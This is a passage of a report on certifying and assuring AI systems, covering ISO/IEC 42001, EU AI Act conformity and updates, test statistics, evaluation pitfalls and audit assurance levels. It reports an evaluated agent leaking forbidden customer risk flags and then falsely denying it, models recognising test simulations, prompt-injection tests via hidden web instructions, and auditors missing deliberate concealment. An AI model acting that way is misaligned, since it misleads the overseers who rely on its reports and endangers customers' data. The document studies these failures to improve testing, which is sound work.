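Companies can already get several voluntary certificates. The main one for management systems is based on ISO/IEC 42001. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply this standard, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, so a bank that uses a chatbot could hold the same certificate as the chatbot's developer. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems.

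An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The Commission asked for another standard, EN 18286, because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system in the Act. BSI describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for good governance across an organisation, and EN 18286 as specific to high-risk systems under the Act. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could reasonably reuse much of its paperwork for EN 18286, but it would have to check the differences clause by clause.

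Other schemes concern AI systems themselves:

- **Trusted AI** comes from TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the assessor TÜV AUSTRIA, a software research centre and the University of Linz. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release, presents it as a way for companies to have AI systems independently assessed and certified before the law requires it.
- **BSI's new schemes**, launched in October 2026, cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management, as Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports. The biometric and language model schemes focus on particular technologies, while risk management is closer to the development process.
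- **The German TÜV organisations** will start a joint programme in 2027 with three different assessments. The pilot participants were a software company, a nursing-care project and the police of Baden-Württemberg, according to Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*. The organisations plan to use what they learned in the final criteria.
- **IEEE CertifAIEd**, from the engineering association IEEE, concerns ethics. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, bias and privacy.
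- **AIUC-1** is for AI agents, meaning systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing records. It combines a review of the company's safeguards with attempts to make the agent misbehave.
- **Singapore's AI Verify** is a government-backed testing framework with software that a company can run on its own system. The company gets a report and not a pass or fail, so in ISO and IEC's vocabulary this is first-party assessment unless an outsider takes over the work.
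- **Malta's programme**, one of the earliest, is unusual because a state body, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, issues the certificate.

The TÜV pilot includes a police force. A voluntary certificate could supply some of the outside scrutiny that the AI Act does not require for most police software, although a force that volunteers for assessment is probably not the one that most needs it.

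In 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British body with the same initials) published a draft of another audit framework, A5. According to usd's *A5* (2026), it is for organisations that provide, operate or oversee AI. With so many schemes, a company may be able to choose one whose criteria its product already meets.

BSI found that only 24% of business leaders had an AI governance programme. A company without one could hardly pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, so at most about a quarter of the companies in BSI's survey could have held the certificate. BSI sells services to close this gap, so it has an interest in pointing it out.

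To find out whether certificates make AI safer, researchers would need to compare harm from certified and uncertified systems in similar use, not just count certificates. They would also need to rule out that careful companies are more likely to apply. Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, faced the same difficulty. The comparison would be easier for product certificates than for a management certificate that may cover dozens of products, because researchers can test certified and uncertified products in the same way.

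### Detailed rules and outcome goals

A fixed rule, such as the 80% ratio for hiring software, is easy to check. Two assessors with the same data should get the same answer, buyers can compare products, and a small company knows what it has to achieve. But developers may work towards the rule and neglect everything else. For example, software that treats men and women alike but rejects nearly everyone over 55 would pass.

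Detailed rules also go out of date. The risk management standard is due to be published nearly four years after the Commission's first request in May 2023. A particular test fixed at the start would have been outdated before any provider could use it. The Commission told the drafters to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which in AI changes much faster than the committee writes standards.

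Goals such as "appropriate accuracy" last longer and can apply to systems that nobody foresaw, but they are harder to enforce. If an authority objects that the hiring software makes too many mistakes, the company can reply that its accuracy is appropriate for a tool that only assists recruiters, and a court may have to choose between two experts. Certificates based on such a goal are also hard to compare.

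The draft standard on risk management takes a middle course by requiring providers to write down objective criteria, which an authority can later hold them to. But a company that accepts a ratio of 60% and one that insists on 95% could both conform, and an employer could not tell them apart unless they published their figures.

It would be better to specify the measurement method in the standard, require providers to publish the results, and let a public authority set the minimum for each use. The authority could then raise the minimum for hiring software without revising the whole standard. The Commission could try this through common specifications, and minimum accuracy for hiring software would be a sensible place to start.

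## What a test can and cannot establish

Once an authority has set a minimum standard, such as a maximum error rate for hiring software, a laboratory has to find out whether a particular system meets it. The laboratory can test the system on only some cases and must infer from those how it would perform on the rest. Part of that inference is simple arithmetic, but it rests on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

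### How a laboratory reaches a verdict

Suppose a retailer wants a certificate for an AI agent that handles refunds. The agent reads customer records, checks the company's policy and sends emails, and it must not reveal the company's internal notes to customers. The laboratory would work through five steps:

1. Define the use: who will talk to the agent, which tools it has, and exactly what counts as a failure.
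2. Sample cases, ideally at random from real refund requests.
3. Run the cases in a copy of the retailer's email and database, so that no real money moves, and record every step.
4. Score each record against the criteria.
5. Compare the result, with a margin for chance, with a threshold fixed in advance.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly evaluated data leaks by AI agents. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that each institute gave three models 12 office and customer-service tasks, ten times each, while another model played the user. Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, worded as factually as possible. For example, a criterion would be whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), not whether it contained "sensitive information".

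The scoring covered the agent's actions as well as its final answer. In one refund run, the agent recognised that it must not share a customer's internal risk flags, shared them anyway, and falsely reported that it had not. The institutes also scored safety separately from success at the task, because an agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it. For one model in the Korean runs, 19% of the safety criteria on one set of tasks could not be tested for this reason. Counting those criteria as passes would have raised the model's safety score because it had failed at the tasks.

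### The rule of three

Even if the refund agent passes every test without a leak, it may still leak occasionally. The laboratory needs to know how often that could happen.

Call the true failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives is the solution of:

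(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials run without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To show that the agent leaks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the laboratory therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a leak. At one conversation a minute, day and night, that takes about three weeks.

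The 95% means that an agent failing exactly 1 time in 10,000 would pass the test about 5% of the time, and a worse agent would pass less often. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

A perfect result on a small test does not rule out a substantial failure rate. In Singapore's runs of its own six tasks, one model met every safety criterion in all 60 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate. The Korean institute ran the same tasks another 60 times and found a safety failure in one run.

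The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure login, uses the rule to certify fingerprint and face recognition components. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) calls for at least 245 test subjects at the stricter levels. Comparing each subject with every other gives 245 × 244 ÷ 2 = 29,890 pairs, and if the software never mistakes one person for another, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is about 1 in 10,000. Software can make these comparisons from stored samples, so the trials take little work. The refund agent can't be tested this way, because two recorded conversations can't be combined to make a third.

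FIDO requires only 80% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 1.61. Software exactly at the limit would then pass about one time in five.

### Allowing some failures

Requiring zero failures makes it unlikely that a bad system will pass, and takes the fewest trials, but it also fails many good systems. An agent that leaks once in 20,000 conversations, half the rate allowed, will leak 1.5 times on average in 30,000 trials and has only a 22% chance of passing.

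The laboratory can make the test fairer by running more trials and allowing a few failures. In every row of this table, an agent that leaks exactly once in 10,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 45% | 99% |
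| 10 | 170,000 | 76% | Over 99% |

Developers can also protect themselves by aiming for an error rate well below the limit, and the FIDO Alliance assumes that they do. In its simulation of 298,900 comparisons, software could make up to 23 errors and still pass, an observed rate of about 1 in 13,000. At 95% confidence, it could make no more than 17 errors.

A test protects the public less if developers can apply repeatedly. An agent with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A scheme should therefore require developers to disclose earlier failures, including those at other laboratories.

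The same calculation applies separately to each group of people. If 300 of the 30,000 conversations are in Polish and all go well, the upper bound on the failure rate for Polish speakers is 1%, a hundred times higher than the bound for all 30,000. Anyone testing for bias therefore needs a large enough sample of every group.

### Cases unlike real use

The rule of three applies only to the kinds of cases the laboratory sampled. If the test customers are all polite, 30,000 clean trials may be little evidence of how the system will handle furious ones. FIDO's test population includes nobody under 18, and its rules advise against including identical twins. A certificate is therefore almost no evidence that a phone can tell young identical twins apart.

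Most published AI tests do not closely resemble real use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. The team searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 that qualified. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27% did so in part. Using such data can bias the results. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the sums easy, so a model's score on them does not predict how it will handle harder numbers.

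In tests of agents, simulated tools may also behave differently from real ones. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise by a network of government AI institutes, which gave two models 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks in each of nine languages. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept common GitHub search terms, so agents that followed the real site's conventions got errors they would not have met in practice.

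Testing how a model converses is also a poor substitute for testing how it acts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that the network had previously examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In the agent exercise, the average pass rates were only about 46% and 23%. Even the best results were below those for the worst category in the preceding conversational exercise, though the models and tasks differed.

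Seah and colleagues observed that models sometimes recognise that they are in a simulation, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Failures that come together

Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. A laboratory that writes 300 refund scenarios and runs each 100 times has 30,000 trials, but an agent that mishandles a scenario once will probably do so repeatedly. Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results are within a scenario. If ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 trials count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

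Repeating a task is still useful up to a point. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, two models attempted each of 79 coding puzzles ten times. One model solved 45 of the puzzles only some of the time, and the other model did so with 39, so a single run would often have been misleading. But Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty stopped falling noticeably after about five attempts, so a laboratory would then do better to spend its time on new tasks.

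FIDO's 29,890 pairs are not independent either, since each person appears in 244 of them. When errors occur, its laboratories account for this by resampling the results person by person at least 1,000 times and measuring how much the error rate varies. Resampling would show no variation if there were no errors, so in that case the scheme uses the rule of three as though the pairs were independent.

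### Users who try to break the system

A failure rate describes how a system performs in ordinary use. A low average rate offers little protection against an attacker, who looks for the one request in a million that makes the system fail and then repeats it.

FIDO Alliance says that its main error rate covers only impostors who make no effort and present their own face or finger. It tests for attacks separately. Laboratories try 14 kinds of fake, and a component can qualify even if it accepts up to 7% or 15% of attempts with each kind, depending on the level. A certified component can therefore have an error rate below 0.01% for strangers using their own face or finger and of several per cent for people with a good fake.

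Even an unsophisticated attacker can bring out failures in an agent. In one of Singapore's tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent for supplier information it was not authorised to share. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed the customer's task correctly every time, but neither had a fully safe run. The third model was safe in every run.

Attack tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Seah and colleagues hid malicious instructions in web pages and social media profiles to see whether agents would obey them. Some agents copied the instruction as text, apparently without treating it as something to act on. These agents passed the test, but a more realistic attack might have worked on them.

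### Tests that leak into training

A model that has seen the questions during training can answer from memory. Bean and colleagues warn that this is likely even when developers act in good faith, because models learn from huge collections of online text that include published tests. About 43% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from older ones, which adds to the risk. They cite GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind written by researchers.

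A benchmark can also leak into models more slowly. If developers keep the techniques that raise a benchmark score and drop the rest, their models come to suit that benchmark even if they were never trained on the answers.

Laboratories can keep some questions secret, generate new ones by computer, and check whether a model has already learned the material. They also have to stop the developer from watching the test, so Brundage and colleagues propose secure testing environments where the developer can neither observe nor influence the work. A public standard can still specify the method, because a developer can know how the laboratory will choose refund requests without knowing which ones it will choose.

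### Scores that do not measure the property named

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence of what it is meant to measure. A "safety" test, for example, might mostly measure whether a model refuses rude questions.

Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% of the benchmarks came with evidence of validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. Certifiers should still be wary of treating a published benchmark's title as the name of a requirement.

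Scoring can also go wrong. Laboratories often have a language model judge the results because people can't read tens of thousands of records. The joint exercise used two such judges. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. If a judge misses a fifth of all failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 8,000, not 1 in 10,000.

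Two laboratories can get different results even with the same tasks, criteria and judge. The network had compared two testing platforms in its pilot exercise, according to the US standards agency NIST. The Singaporean and Korean institutes went further, each building its own test environment. On Singapore's tasks, one model completed 58% of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's environment and 35% in Korea's. The safety results nearly matched, so almost all of the gap came from correctness. With a pass mark of 50%, whether the model passed would have depended on which laboratory the developer chose. A scheme that licenses several laboratories should therefore have them all test the same reference system from time to time and compare the scores.

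### What the assessor is allowed to see

An assessor who can use only the public product can report how it behaved in the cases they tried. If the product refuses to explain how to make a poison, the assessor can't tell whether the model can't explain it or a filter blocked the answer.

An assessor with access through an API, the interface that programmers use, can learn what could happen if the safeguards failed, provided the developer supplies several versions of the model and lets the assessor switch off the filters. An assessor who can examine the model's internal workings or train it further can also look for abilities that the model has but does not display. The AI Act's restrictions on access to the trained model may matter little for face recognition, but they would hinder this search.

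An assessor needs access to the developer's records and staff to answer questions about the developer itself. Test logs let the assessor repeat some of the developer's tests and check whether it reported only the favorable results. Release checklists and meeting minutes show whether managers followed their own rules. Interviews can reveal differences between the written procedure and what staff actually do.

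Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a correct finding about one part of a company that misleads people about the whole. An assessor might examine the best-known model while staff use a riskier one internally. The version in the laboratory might have different filters from the one on sale, or two components that are safe separately might be dangerous together. A company with a well-protected product may also fail to secure its trained models against theft, and a thief can run a stolen model without the product's safeguards.

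### Four levels of assurance

To show how far readers can rely on an audit of a leading AI developer, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the assessor does | What this can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, mostly through an API, and largely trusts the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
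| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating company tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Negligence; selective reporting | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years with full access to its models | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

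The levels describe confidence in the finding, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a developer's safeguards are very poor. An assessor also cannot reach a higher level just by running more trials. An audit that found no problems in ten million conversations through an API would still be at AAL-1 if the assessor took the company's word that customers get the same version.

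The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level of existing practice and thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They acknowledged that some other fields would not call work at AAL-1 an audit. That is a good reason to print the level on any certificate, because the public will probably assume that an "audited" company could not easily have deceived its auditor.

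### Examining process and outcome together

The assurance levels set out how deep to look, but an assessor also needs a procedure. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype that covers both how an organisation made a system and how the system turned out. It has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what, from executives to the people the system affects
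- interview questions for each of these roles
- a grid for grading each stage of the work, from the original idea to monitoring after launch
- a template for the final report

The grid has separate rows for process and outcome, each with four grades from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The report then gives the whole system one of four overall ratings, the lowest meaning that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. Such a rating is useful in any scheme, since a company that withholds its records should not get the benefit of the doubt.

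The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. A large company had already abandoned the first, a tool for labelling business documents, and the researchers interviewed four of its staff. The second, a tool for allocating housing assistance, was still in testing at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people.

The interviews revealed problems that a laboratory test would probably have missed. The document tool existed largely because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI. In the housing project, a staff member who would use the tool asked how it would affect people and could not get concrete information. In one of the projects, the developers did not properly consult the intended users and ended up "building something that no one was asking for". Kim and colleagues conclude that an assessment may be most valuable before development starts, when changes are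 easy to make and the people who made the decisions have not yet left.

Six experts in AI assurance or governance also judged the prototype after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn, but one thought it too general and another considered it less applicable to general-purpose AI. Some expected different assessors to give different grades. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for it.

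The pilots are early evidence that the method can find problems, but not that it makes systems better. The researchers applied their own prototype, and part of their funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells assurance services. They did not interview anyone who needed housing. They also did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents, so the pilots tested the questions about process much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. A proper trial would have separate teams of assessors grade the same system with full access to its records, then check whether their grades agreed and whether the system improved.

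## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

An EU certificate for a stand-alone high-risk AI system can last up to four years. A developer that updates its system every six weeks releases about 35 versions in that time, and the assessor may have tested only one of them. For AI in regulated products, the limit is five years, or about 43 versions.

Article 44 of the AI Act sets these limits. *Article 44 Certificates*, a page from the AI compliance company Holistic AI, notes that the article has not changed since the Act was adopted. A notified body can extend a certificate only after reassessing the system. The maker of the hiring tool in the earlier example assesses its own product, so it has no certificate to renew. Its declaration of conformity has no expiry date, but the company must keep it up to date.

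To handle updates, a scheme can certify one version only, retest every change, approve a range of changes in advance, or certify the way the developer makes changes. Suppose, for example, that a company has certified software that looks for signs of lung disease on chest scans. Hospitals then start buying a new type of scanner, and the software does worse on its images, so the company retrains the model on several thousand scans from the new machines.

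### Certifying one frozen version

If the certificate covers only the original version, hospitals that want a certified product have to keep using that version. They know exactly what the assessor tested, but as more hospitals replace their scanners, the old version will miss more patients while its certificate stays the same.

A frozen version also keeps its security flaws. The United States has long dealt with this problem in cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. Under the federal standard FIPS 140, a laboratory tests a module, and NIST reviews the report and issues a certificate for that exact version. If the vendor later fixes a vulnerability, the certificate still covers the flawed version and not the repaired one.

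NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated 4 December 2026) nevertheless "strongly" recommends installing the patch first and having it validated quickly afterwards, but leaves the decision to each organisation. An organisation that follows the advice will run safer software for a while without a certificate that covers it. Once NIST has validated the fix, it normally removes the vulnerable version from the certificate.

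AI schemes should copy this. If someone finds that typing a certain sentence makes the retailer's refund agent reveal customer records, the retailer should install a fix the same day and have the laboratory test it afterwards.

### Retesting after a change

NIST does not require a full test after every change. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, in its May 2025 edition, lists 12 types of submission. These four matter most here:

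| Change to the module | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| No effect on security | Confirms this and tests the affected parts |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Checks that the vendor changed nothing else, tests the affected parts and repeats some standard tests |
| Less than 30% of the security features | Tests the affected parts and repeats the full set of standard tests |
| Anything larger | Tests the module as if it were new |

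The laboratory works out the 30% separately for each kind of feature, so changing 2 of 10 security services counts as 20%. This would not work for the lung software, because retraining can slightly alter almost every number in a model. An assessor would instead have to measure how the model's behaviour changed.

Retesting also takes time. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge that NIST's reviews have historically struggled to keep pace. In slides from October 2025, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process and only seven validations in August and September, and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. One Amazon module spent at least 377 days in process before NIST finished with it in June 2026, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that tracks certificates. It spent 329 of those days waiting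 for a review to start. An Intel module also tracked there took at least 341 days. In either period, a developer on a six-week release cycle would have produced eight or nine newer versions.

The queue has since shortened. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules in process on 24 July 2026, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 181 on 30 November. Of the 13 modules then waiting for a reviewer, eight had waited 18 days or less. Four, all from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025. NIST may not be responsible for that delay, because a review can't start until the laboratory pays a fee.

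The whole process still takes months. Some of the reviews on the November list had been open since July or August. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still on NIST's list more than six months later. According to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026), OpenSSL 3.5, a widely used encryption library, received its certificate about 19 months after its release. Customers whose products contain the library must then wait for their suppliers to adopt the validated version. Security patches may move faster, since NIST has an expedited process for them.

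A certificate can also become outdated when the requirements change. On 21 September 2026, certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard moved to a historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

### Which changes need a new EU assessment

The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), in the text compiled by Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

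Retraining the lung software does not alter its purpose, but it is harder to tell whether it affects compliance. The Act requires appropriate accuracy, and retraining is meant to change the accuracy. The company could argue that a more accurate system still complies, so nothing relevant has changed. An authority could answer that nobody knows whether it still complies until someone tests it, including on the old scanners.

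The definition also concerns a single change and doesn't mention changes that add up. Each of 35 updates might be too small to count, but together they could make the system very different from the one the assessor saw. An assessor can guard against this by comparing each new version with the one it originally certified.

It therefore matters who makes the judgement. The maker of a certified face recognition system must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. The supplement is valid only as long as the certificate is. The maker of a hiring tool makes the judgement alone, at least until an authority asks about it.

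*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the EU's medical device regulation has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification and handles changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality management system and supervision by the notified body. The lung software company may therefore have to judge the same retraining under two different sets of rules.

### Approving changes in advance

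A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning its changes. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined those changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The lung software doesn't learn in the hospital, since the company retrains it and sends out a new version. The definition of a substantial modification should still help the company, because it excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned.

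The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also notes. "We will retrain the model on new data" describes a planned change but gives an assessor almost nothing specific to approve. A provider that assesses its own system both writes the plan and approves it, so it has little reason to be more precise.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has more detailed guidance. It traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and generally expects a new submission for later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Since 2019 it has been developing an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is not legally binding, recommends that a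 plan have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. For the lung software, the plan might allow retraining on scans from new machines, require a test on patients whose scans the company did not use in training, and set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy on older machines. If an update passed, the company could release it at once, but it would need to go back to the FDA before making the software look for cancer as well. A plan does not give general permission for new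 uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains.

One product, Fibresolve, has been through this process. It analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan included. The second version adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

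| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified (of 83) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without it correctly cleared (of 217) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan allowed the new version to be at most ten percentage points worse on either measure, after a margin for chance. The new version passed easily. It diagnosed three more patients and raised three fewer false alarms, which could be chance, so the study is good evidence that the update did no great harm but weak evidence that it helped. Ten points is also a generous allowance for software that originally found only 41% of patients, because a drop that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find.

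Fibresolve's test compared the update with the version the FDA had authorised, which is important when there are many updates. If a company compared each version only with the one before, and each lost two points, five updates would use up the whole ten-point allowance without any of them failing.

Reusing the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but over 35 versions the software could become tuned to those 300 people, as models do to a benchmark. Testing each release on new patients would require 10,500 in all, and a confirmed diagnosis is hard to get. In the Fibresolve test, surgeons had taken lung tissue from 94.7% of the patients. The scans also came from collections made between 2005 and 2018, so a test like this could not show whether retraining had helped with scanners introduced after 2018.

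Few manufacturers use these plans. Of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had one, according to research described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers looked for four elements, the three parts above and a plan for notifying users, and 72% of the plans reported all four. They could not identify why so few manufacturers use the plans. One possible reason is that a company has to know what it will want to change before it has sold the first version.

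### Certifying how the developer makes changes

An assessor could instead examine the company's procedure for updates: where new scans come from, which tests each version must pass, and who can stop a release. If the procedure is sound, the certificate covers every version that goes through it. The company can then respond immediately to new scanners, even ones nobody foresaw.

The weakness is the same as in the earlier hiring software example, where a manager followed the procedure correctly and approved a biased product. The assessor can reduce this risk by retesting randomly chosen releases without telling the company in advance which ones. If 4 of 35 releases are seriously worse than they should be, retesting five would catch at least one of the four about 48% of the time, and retesting ten about 76%. Hospitals might already have used a bad version for weeks by the time a retest catches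 it.

Spot checks therefore work best alongside a plan approved in advance. The lung software company could release updates that stay within the plan, and the assessor could retest a sample of them. Any other update would need a new assessment before release.

### Changes made by someone else

So far the company has controlled every update. But a hospital might fine-tune the lung software, which means training it further on data from its own patients. If 50 hospitals did this, there would be 50 different models with only one certificate among them.

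Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment of the modified system even if the hospital only uses it itself. Few hospitals would want this responsibility. The company could block fine-tuning, or include it in the original assessment by specifying which settings hospitals may change and which test the fine-tuned system must pass. To run that test, hospitals would need enough patients with confirmed diagnoses.

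A supplier can also change the system. For example, the lung software might draft the radiologist's report using a general-purpose model that another company runs over the internet. If that company replaces the model, the drafts may change overnight even though nobody has touched the lung software. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't require the provider to have made the change, so the provider could need a new assessment because of its supplier's decision.

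The provider can partly protect itself by contract. It can ask for a fixed version of the model, several months' notice before that version is withdrawn, and early access to the replacement. It can also run the same test cases every day to detect unannounced changes. If the old model is withdrawn before the assessor has finished assessing the new one, the provider must either switch off the drafting feature or run a version that the certificate doesn't cover.

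## Licensing the assessors

A government can let AI developers hire any outside assessor they like, keep a public register of assessors, or approve only those that meet its criteria. In 2026 California adopted both a register and a system of approval, but its law on approved assessors doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois, by contrast, requires the largest AI developers to have an annual audit but has no list of approved auditors.

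### Regulatory markets

The American proposals resemble an idea called regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put forward in 2019. Hadfield and Clark thought that governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies could not be left to regulate themselves. They proposed to divide the work:

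1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

Suppose the government requires the hiring software from earlier sections to shortlist qualified women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. One private regulator might test every release before sale. Another might monitor the software's decisions as employers use it, and intervene when the ratio drops below 85%. If monitoring is cheaper and just as effective, companies will switch to it without any change in the law.

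Unlike an ordinary assessor, a private regulator in this sense designs the detailed rules it applies. The government still has to set the target, which means deciding how much bias or risk is acceptable.

### Competing on leniency

Companies may choose whichever regulator asks the least of them. A strict regulator would then lose clients until it relaxed its rules or closed.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government regulate the regulators. A regulator whose clients miss the target loses its licence and all its business. Whether this deters leniency depends on how likely the regulator is to be caught. Suppose that passing weak systems would earn a regulator an extra $1 million, and that its licence is worth $10 million in future profits. If q is the chance that the government finds out and revokes the licence, the expected loss is q × $10 million, so leniency is profitable when q is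 below 10%.

For the hiring software, the government could probably reach 10% by collecting employers' shortlists and calculating the ratio. Doing the same for rare disasters is much harder. Suppose a private regulator supervises 20 developers for five years and none of them causes a catastrophe. By the rule of three, those 100 developer-years rule out only a risk above about 3% per developer per year. If a careless regulator let each developer run a yearly risk of 0.1%, there would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in those five years. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulator's methods and repeat some of its tests, which takes the expertise that the private regulators were supposed to provide.

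The way a government rewards regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used evolutionary game theory to model a regulatory market in which companies and regulators gradually adopt the most successful strategies. They found that governments can easily choose the wrong incentives. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their conduct to how closely each regulator checks. A regulator that invests in better methods then has little unsafe behaviour to catch, so it has little reason to invest.

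Bova and his co-authors recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The recommendation comes from a model rather than from observing real regulators, and it again relies on the government being able to find what the regulators missed.

### California's approved assessors

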